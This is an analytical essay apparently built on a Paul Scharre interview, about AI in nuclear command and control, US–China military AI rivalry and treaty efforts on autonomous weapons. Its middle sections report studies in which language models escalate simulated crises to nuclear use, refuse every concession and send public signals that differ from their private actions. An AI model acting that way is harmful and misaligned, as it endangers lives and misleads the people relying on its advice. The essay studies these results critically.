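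Scharre sees a legitimate case for using AI with nuclear weapons, since it might make them safer and more dependable. It might also give leaders more time to decide. A large first strike could destroy many missiles in their silos, so leaders are tempted to "launch on warning", before the attack arrives, which leaves them minutes to judge whether the warning is real.

In September 1983 this judgement fell to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on watch in a bunker outside Moscow. A satellite warning system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov knew that the system was new and that new Soviet technology often didn't work. He also thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.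 Sunlight glinting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

Scharre says an automated system would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". This is true, but someone could have programmed it to wait for radar confirmation. Waiting would have delayed its response by some minutes, because radar can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, later than a satellite can. Petrov's other two reasons are harder to turn into rules, and they are better evidence for Scharre's view.

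Petrov's case is one example of good judgement, and it is famous because he was right. Another officer might have passed the alarm on. Even if Petrov had passed it on, he didn't control the missiles, so his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

Scharre's other Soviet example is VRYAN, a 1980s intelligence programme meant to predict a surprise American attack. It gathered information on possible signs of preparation, such as stocks in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents sent in bogus information. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later described colleagues in London reporting alarming signs they didn't believe. A better algorithm would not have fixed this, because the problem was the information people gave it.

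Rodriguez objects that Petrov's story is stronger evidence against rigid programs than against modern AI, because a language model can take into account what a nuclear war would mean and developers can train it to be cautious. It might well flag a launch of five missiles as odd, as Petrov did.

Scharre answers that "they might, maybe," but he doubts that they would do so reliably. Nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, and AI systems often do badly in situations unlike their training. Nobody can test such a system in real conditions either. If it put the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, its explanation might not reflect how it reached that number. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that no simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis.

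People haven't had practice with real nuclear attacks either, so the lack of tests can't by itself show that they are better than machines at judging them. Scharre also prefers people because they understand the moral stakes. That is a reason to make people responsible for the decision, but it is weaker evidence that they will decide correctly.

### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments can at least show how consistently language models behave. In the best-known ones, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

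The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying for nuclear warning, where there is always a deadline. However, Payne notes that he couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

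The headline figure, tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, sounds more extreme than the models' individual choices. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. An average game had about 31 actions by the two sides together. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being nuclear, the share of games with at least one would be

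1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96.

Real choices in a game aren't independent, but this shows how a modest rate per action can produce nuclear use in nearly every game.

The critique also objects to how Payne simulated accidents. When a player took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three steps more severe, never less. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and in two of them this rule had escalated a less severe action chosen by GPT-5.2. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

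In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) are not surprised that models escalate. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Models also learn from what governments say in public, where they exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it.

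Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) address Scharre's question about reliability more directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Some of this variation comes from the setup, since the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves randomness in the answers. Even so, this is poor consistency for an adviser that might be consulted only once.

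The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game was deliberately amoral, and launching guaranteed victory, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a real strike.

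These results support Scharre's doubts about reliability, though developers have since replaced most of the models. None of the three experiments tested whether a model could judge if a warning was real, as Petrov had to. Rodriguez could still be right about that, but past alarms can't settle the question because every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. A program that always answered "false alarm" would have been right every time, but it would miss a real attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly concludes that nobody can yet verify whether a model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

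### Uses that Scharre favours

Scharre would happily use image classifiers to track mobile missile launchers, a use that passes his test. He opposes a system that estimates the probability of an attack, but would consider a narrower one that looks for reasons an alarm could be false. It might list possible causes, such as a loaded training tape, a research rocket launch or a failed sensor, which people could then check.

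The system's deliberate bias is its appeal, but it also means that the system would produce a case for a false alarm even during a real attack. Leaders desperate for good news might believe it. The danger is smaller if the system gives them a list of things to check instead of a verdict.

His other proposal extends an existing rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two independent ways of sensing a launch, such as satellites and radar. For the riskiest uses of AI, he suggests comparing two systems with different algorithms and different training data. Suppose each raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both will raise one together in only 0.01 per cent of cases. But if each also misses 1 per cent of real attacks, requiring both to agree nearly doubles the misses, to about 2 per cent, so the always/never dilemma remains.

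It is also harder to get independent checks from software than from sensors. Sunlight on clouds can fool a satellite but not a radar. But two models may have been trained on many of the same texts, and neither will have been trained on data from a real nuclear attack. The five models that kept launching in Touchent's game came from five different companies.

#### The pledge on human control

If Scharre could have one binding international rule for AI in nuclear command, he would require people to keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. He calls this "a really low bar to clear". It is already US policy, and President Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed on it in 2024. Britain and France have made similar statements, and Scharre would like Russia to join them. Jensen and colleagues count Russia, India and Pakistan as having also made such a commitment "in some form", which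 leaves Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states without one.

The pledge doesn't settle how much AI may do before the decision. A president who relies on software to filter the warnings and rank the options before approving a launch is still formally in control. Scharre says it is "really uncertain" what the American policy means in practice. He wants the military to work out, in secret if necessary, which uses the policy allows.

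A pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control would be very difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the degree of human control depends on software and procedures, and no nuclear power will open those to a rival that might learn how to attack them. Scharre has no solution, but he thinks the pledge would still be useful because the United States would have no reason to copy a country that cheated. He compares this to biological weapons, which the United States would not want even if others kept small secret programmes, because they could so easily harm the side that used them.

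That reasoning is weakest for a country that fears a first strike could destroy its weapons or kill its leaders before they can respond. Automatic retaliation might look to it like a way to preserve deterrence. Scharre considers a successful disarming strike extremely unlikely, since the attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at once. But he thinks better sensors and AI may still make countries feel vulnerable, and he suspects this fear is part of the reason for China's nuclear build-up.

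## US–China military competition and limits on autonomous weapons

China's nuclear build-up is part of a wider rivalry with the United States that also includes AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre says the AI competition is "clearly not an arms race" as scholars use the term, though people often call it one. Scholars mean that two countries spend more than normal on their militaries because they are competing with each other, as happened with battleships in the early 20th century and nuclear weapons in the Cold War.

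A couple of years before the interview, Bloomberg reporters went through the US defence budget and estimated that AI made up about 1 per cent of it. The Pentagon had no good figure of its own. Scharre concludes from this that AI isn't a priority for senior officials, whatever they say, and that their real priority is the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft.

The 1 per cent figure is weaker evidence than Scharre suggests. Scholars' definition of an arms race depends on whether spending is unusually high and why, and a small share of the budget can still be growing very fast. Software also costs much less than aircraft and ships, so 1 per cent may buy a lot of it.

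This is also why his denial is consistent with his warning about an "arms race in speed", which concerns how fast each side decides rather than how much it spends. A navy could join such a race without spending more, by changing a setting on missile defences it already owns.

The Pentagon has given autonomy a much higher priority since Scharre's interview. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and notes that the department needs legislation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo,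 the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no law.

Hegseth presented the new command mainly as a response to advances in drone warfare and the lessons of Ukraine. Its purpose is to help the military use existing technology, which fits Scharre's description of the rivalry as a contest of adoption. Creating a headquarters for this purpose isn't enough to constitute an arms race in the scholarly sense.

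### The contest to adopt AI

Scharre expects the US and Chinese militaries to have access to roughly the same AI. The leading American laboratories may be 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese ones, but he thinks that lead "means nothing" if the US military is five or even ten years behind the laboratories. He calls five years a charitable estimate. In his view, the advantage goes to the military that works out what AI is good for and reorganises itself to use it.

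The size of the lag depends on the technology. US forces reportedly used Claude in the Iran war, and Anthropic released the first Claude in 2023, so the lag in that case was less than three years. A one-year lead could matter more with this kind of technology, and most of all in cyberattacks, where a newer model may find flaws that an older one misses.

The long lag is easier to believe for drones. Jake Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces and industry. He found that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data, and that drones still need a lot of work from their pilots. AI made the air strikes on Iran faster and more numerous, but in his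 view it brought no strategic success. He blames the delay on entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base, and doubts that the military can fix these quickly unless the country's existence is threatened.

A major war would remove most of these barriers, but perhaps too late. Steckler points out that mass-producing autonomous drones would require replacements for Chinese components, and that these replacements don't exist yet. Commanders would also have to rewrite doctrine and retrain their forces while fighting. So even if militaries drop their old habits once they start losing, they could still lack the motors and batteries they need.

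#### Data, computing power, talent and institutions

The battlegrounds in the title of Scharre's second book are data, computing power, talent and institutions. He leaves out algorithms because they are hard to keep secret, though he says this could change if the leading labs stopped publishing.

Scharre thinks the United States and China are probably about even in **data**, though some people give China the advantage because its government watches its citizens so closely. The Chinese government doesn't want its technology companies to have the same spying powers as the state, so it has put privacy rules on them. The American platforms Facebook and YouTube each have more than two billion users worldwide.

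The United States has a clear advantage in computing power. The most advanced chips depend on American technology even when they are made in Taiwan, so Washington can block their export to China. Scharre warns that some chips still reach China despite the controls, and that the Trump administration had recently moved to allow some sales.

China produces more of the top AI talent than any other country, but many of its best researchers move to the United States and stay. Scharre thinks the United States is wasting this advantage through its immigration policy. He sees no clear leader in institutions. China's government can act faster, but it is also brittle because its decisions always follow what the top leaders want. His example is the zero-Covid policy, which worked at first and later became destructive.

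The list doesn't fit easily with his view that a lead in models hardly matters, since that lead comes largely from better chips. But militaries also need chips to run models, so the country with more of them can use AI in more places at once. A larger problem is that the list omits manufacturing. American drone makers depend on Chinese parts, which gives China an advantage that none of the four categories covers.

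By the summer of 2026 Scharre was gloomier about the American position. In a *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted by CNAS (2026), he argued that the United States once had large leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons but will have no such advantage in drones and AI, and that it could remain the leading military power only by adapting. CNAS's *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026) summarises his view that the Iran war, from which the weaker side seems to have emerged with the advantage, should not have surprised anyone.

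Earlier in the interview, Scharre explained why cheap drones help weaker forces. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions, which largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet. An American advantage over China in chips does little against an opponent who needs only cheap boats and explosives.

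AI may also make it harder for rivals to judge who would win a war. Each side can count the other's ships and aircraft, but it can't easily tell whose swarm software is better without a fight. Scharre says Xi has told China's military to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. He doubts it will be ready, but the danger is that Xi might believe an invasion could succeed. Scharre also sees an opposing argument, that better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder. For example, American intelligence agencies saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine and told US allies beforehand.

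#### Would China remove people sooner?

Scharre isn't convinced by the argument, which he has heard in Washington, that China will automate more readily because its leaders don't trust their own people. The serving and former Chinese officers he talks to are sceptical of AI, and some want people to supervise it from "above the loop". Officers who meet American analysts may not be typical, but Kania also found no consensus in the PLA for removing people from the loop.

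Scharre worries more about testing. American weapons go through fairly robust tests, whereas the PLA might field an unreliable drone because it feels behind or because Xi has ordered it. Both pressures now exist in Washington too. Trump has ordered faster adoption, and Steckler warned against gutting the department's testing capacity. He argues that soldiers will use AI widely only if they trust it, so skipping tests could slow adoption.

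### The case for a treaty

When Rodriguez asks about a global ban on autonomous weapons, Scharre says he understands the sentiment but thinks a ban is "just not realistic", because no major military power supports one. He doesn't like the present lack of rules either. But the best-known advocates of a treaty are asking for less than a total ban.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says it wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting those that are unpredictable and those that target people, and limiting the rest by type of target and by area, duration and scale of use. The ICRC argues mainly that whoever releases such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will hit, or when and where, which makes it hard to obey the law of war. It also wants states to act early,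 as they did when they prohibited blinding lasers before these came into wide use.

The international campaign Stop Killer Robots wants similar prohibitions. Its *Our policies* would ban weapons without meaningful human control, such as those whose area or time of operation nobody can limit. It would also ban weapons that target humans, even under human control, because the campaign believes that processing people through sensors reduces them to objects. This objection applies equally to a weapon that never makes a mistake.

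UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", in a statement carried by the American radio station WZDM. In August 2026, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously, the Associated Press reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

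Advocates also reject the hope that AI will make war more humane. The ICRC observes that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is good evidence of how militaries have behaved, but weaker evidence against Scharre's claim, which is only that a military could use AI to spare civilians if it tried.

Scharre's main reply is that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has changed what states will accept. Many supporters of a ban come from the movement that won treaties against landmines and cluster munitions after the Cold War. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. Scharre says anyone asking Ukraine to give up weapons that might help it in the war had "better have a really strong case".

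The two sides disagree mainly about whether a ban is worth having without the major powers, and less about how broad it should be. Scharre wants rules that militaries will adopt. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding law and urges them to go ahead even if others refuse. A treaty among those countries would not bind Russia or the United States, but it might make the weapons harder to sell or to defend in public.

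### A ban on weapons that target people

Scharre thinks some narrower rules are worth exploring, including a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want. The ban would still allow anti-materiel autonomous weapons, which attack objects such as radars, tanks and ships.

Scharre thinks militaries would lose less by giving up autonomous weapons that target people. Jamming may cut the radio link to a swarm sent to destroy enemy radars, and waiting for a human decision could make the mission fail. People move slowly, so a human operator can usually keep up with them. He admits that the war in Ukraine weakens this argument, because drones there hunt individual soldiers under heavy jamming.

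The moral argument is better. A tank's crew can abandon it and run, but "you can't stop being a person". If an autonomous weapon mistakes someone for a fighter, or if a fighter wants to surrender, that person has no way to stop being a target. Scharre also imagines a military labelling people as enemies based on their phone contacts, location or social media, and sending swarms after them.

The ban would leave out weapons like the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its makers had reportedly trained it to find fuel containers, which would make it an anti-materiel weapon and therefore legal under this rule. The civilians were near a petrol station and were not its targets. Unlike a tank crew, who know that tanks attract fire, someone walking past a petrol station has no idea that a drone is looking for fuel.

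A rule against targeting people can't prevent such deaths. Existing law forbids attacks on civilian objects and attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. The second half of the ICRC's proposal would address the problem more directly by limiting where and when anti-materiel weapons may operate, for example by keeping them out of cities. Scharre's ban needs something like it. His ban would, however, clearly have forbidden the reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, where the drones were to attack everything they saw.

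The ban would also be hard to verify. The same drone and camera can look for trucks or for people, depending on a list in the drone's software that its owner can change in minutes. Inspectors would have to rely largely on wreckage and patterns of attacks, so they would usually find violations only after people had died.

### Rules for encounters and for testing

Scharre also suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement" for places such as the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait. It would settle how each side's drones should behave and how each side should tell the other what its drones are going to do, without requiring anyone to give up a weapon. The precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, such as not simulating attacks on each other.

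Scharre says such rules are for peacetime, when rivals are testing each other but don't want a war, so they could still help even if, as critics might object, nobody would follow them in wartime. If an American drone boat rammed a Chinese vessel today, the Chinese government could not tell whether someone had ordered it. If the two countries had agreed on a minimum distance, both governments would at least know that the boat had broken a rule, and the US government would find it easier to admit a malfunction.

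This proposal is easier to verify than the anti-personnel ban and the nuclear pledge, because each side can see how close a boat comes without inspecting its software. It also avoids the argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon, since the rules could cover any uncrewed vessel. But predictable behaviour is easy to exploit. A rival that knows a drone will always turn away at 500 metres can push it out of contested water.

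Scharre would also like countries to share norms for testing autonomous weapons. The United States and other Western militaries already encourage others to review new weapons for compliance with the law of war, and he thinks they could do the same for reliability. Accidents don't benefit anyone, so a country gains from better testing even if its rivals do none. That makes this the easiest of his proposals to start, though a government in a hurry could also abandon it with less notice than the others.

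### Geneva, November 2026

States had a chance to start writing binding rules at the review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations, and a clear majority supported a protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the last night. The majority first gave up its demand for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions were gone.

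*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the final mandate gives states until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord. The mandate leaves open whether the accord will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose country's ambassador had chaired the conference, nevertheless called it a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

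Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold, whose publisher campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while US delegates looked for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The same report lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one. The major powers are therefore less united than Scharre's remark suggests, though support for a protocol isn't support for a ban.

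The conference bears out his doubts about a general ban, but it's also discouraging for the narrower ban he proposes. In August Stop Killer Robots had complained that after more than a decade of talks, the draft rules still didn't address anti-personnel weapons. Russia then rejected the word "prohibitions", which even a narrow ban would have needed. The campaign points out that a majority of the parties, 65, can instead call a negotiating conference open to every state. That might produce a treaty, but probably without the countries Scharre most wants to include.

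#### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

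Bessent's version goes much further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. A strict reading would forbid the automatic mode of a warship's missile defence, while a loose one would allow almost anything, because a person always switches the weapon on. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to either reading.

An earlier summit produced something closer to Scharre's incidents agreement. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents in September. A channel helps governments explain an accident after it happens, but Scharre also wants rules that make accidents less likely.

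#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, a US supplier, also tried to set a limit. CNAS's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) recounts how the company's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed just before the Iran war because of a dispute over Anthropic's safeguards. A company can set such a limit without the consent of 128 states, but the limit covers only its own models, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with looser limits.

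Autonomous weapons don't need a model like Claude, as the small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone shows. Anthropic's condition did not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, and neither do the treaty proposals. Even the strictest proposal would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision.
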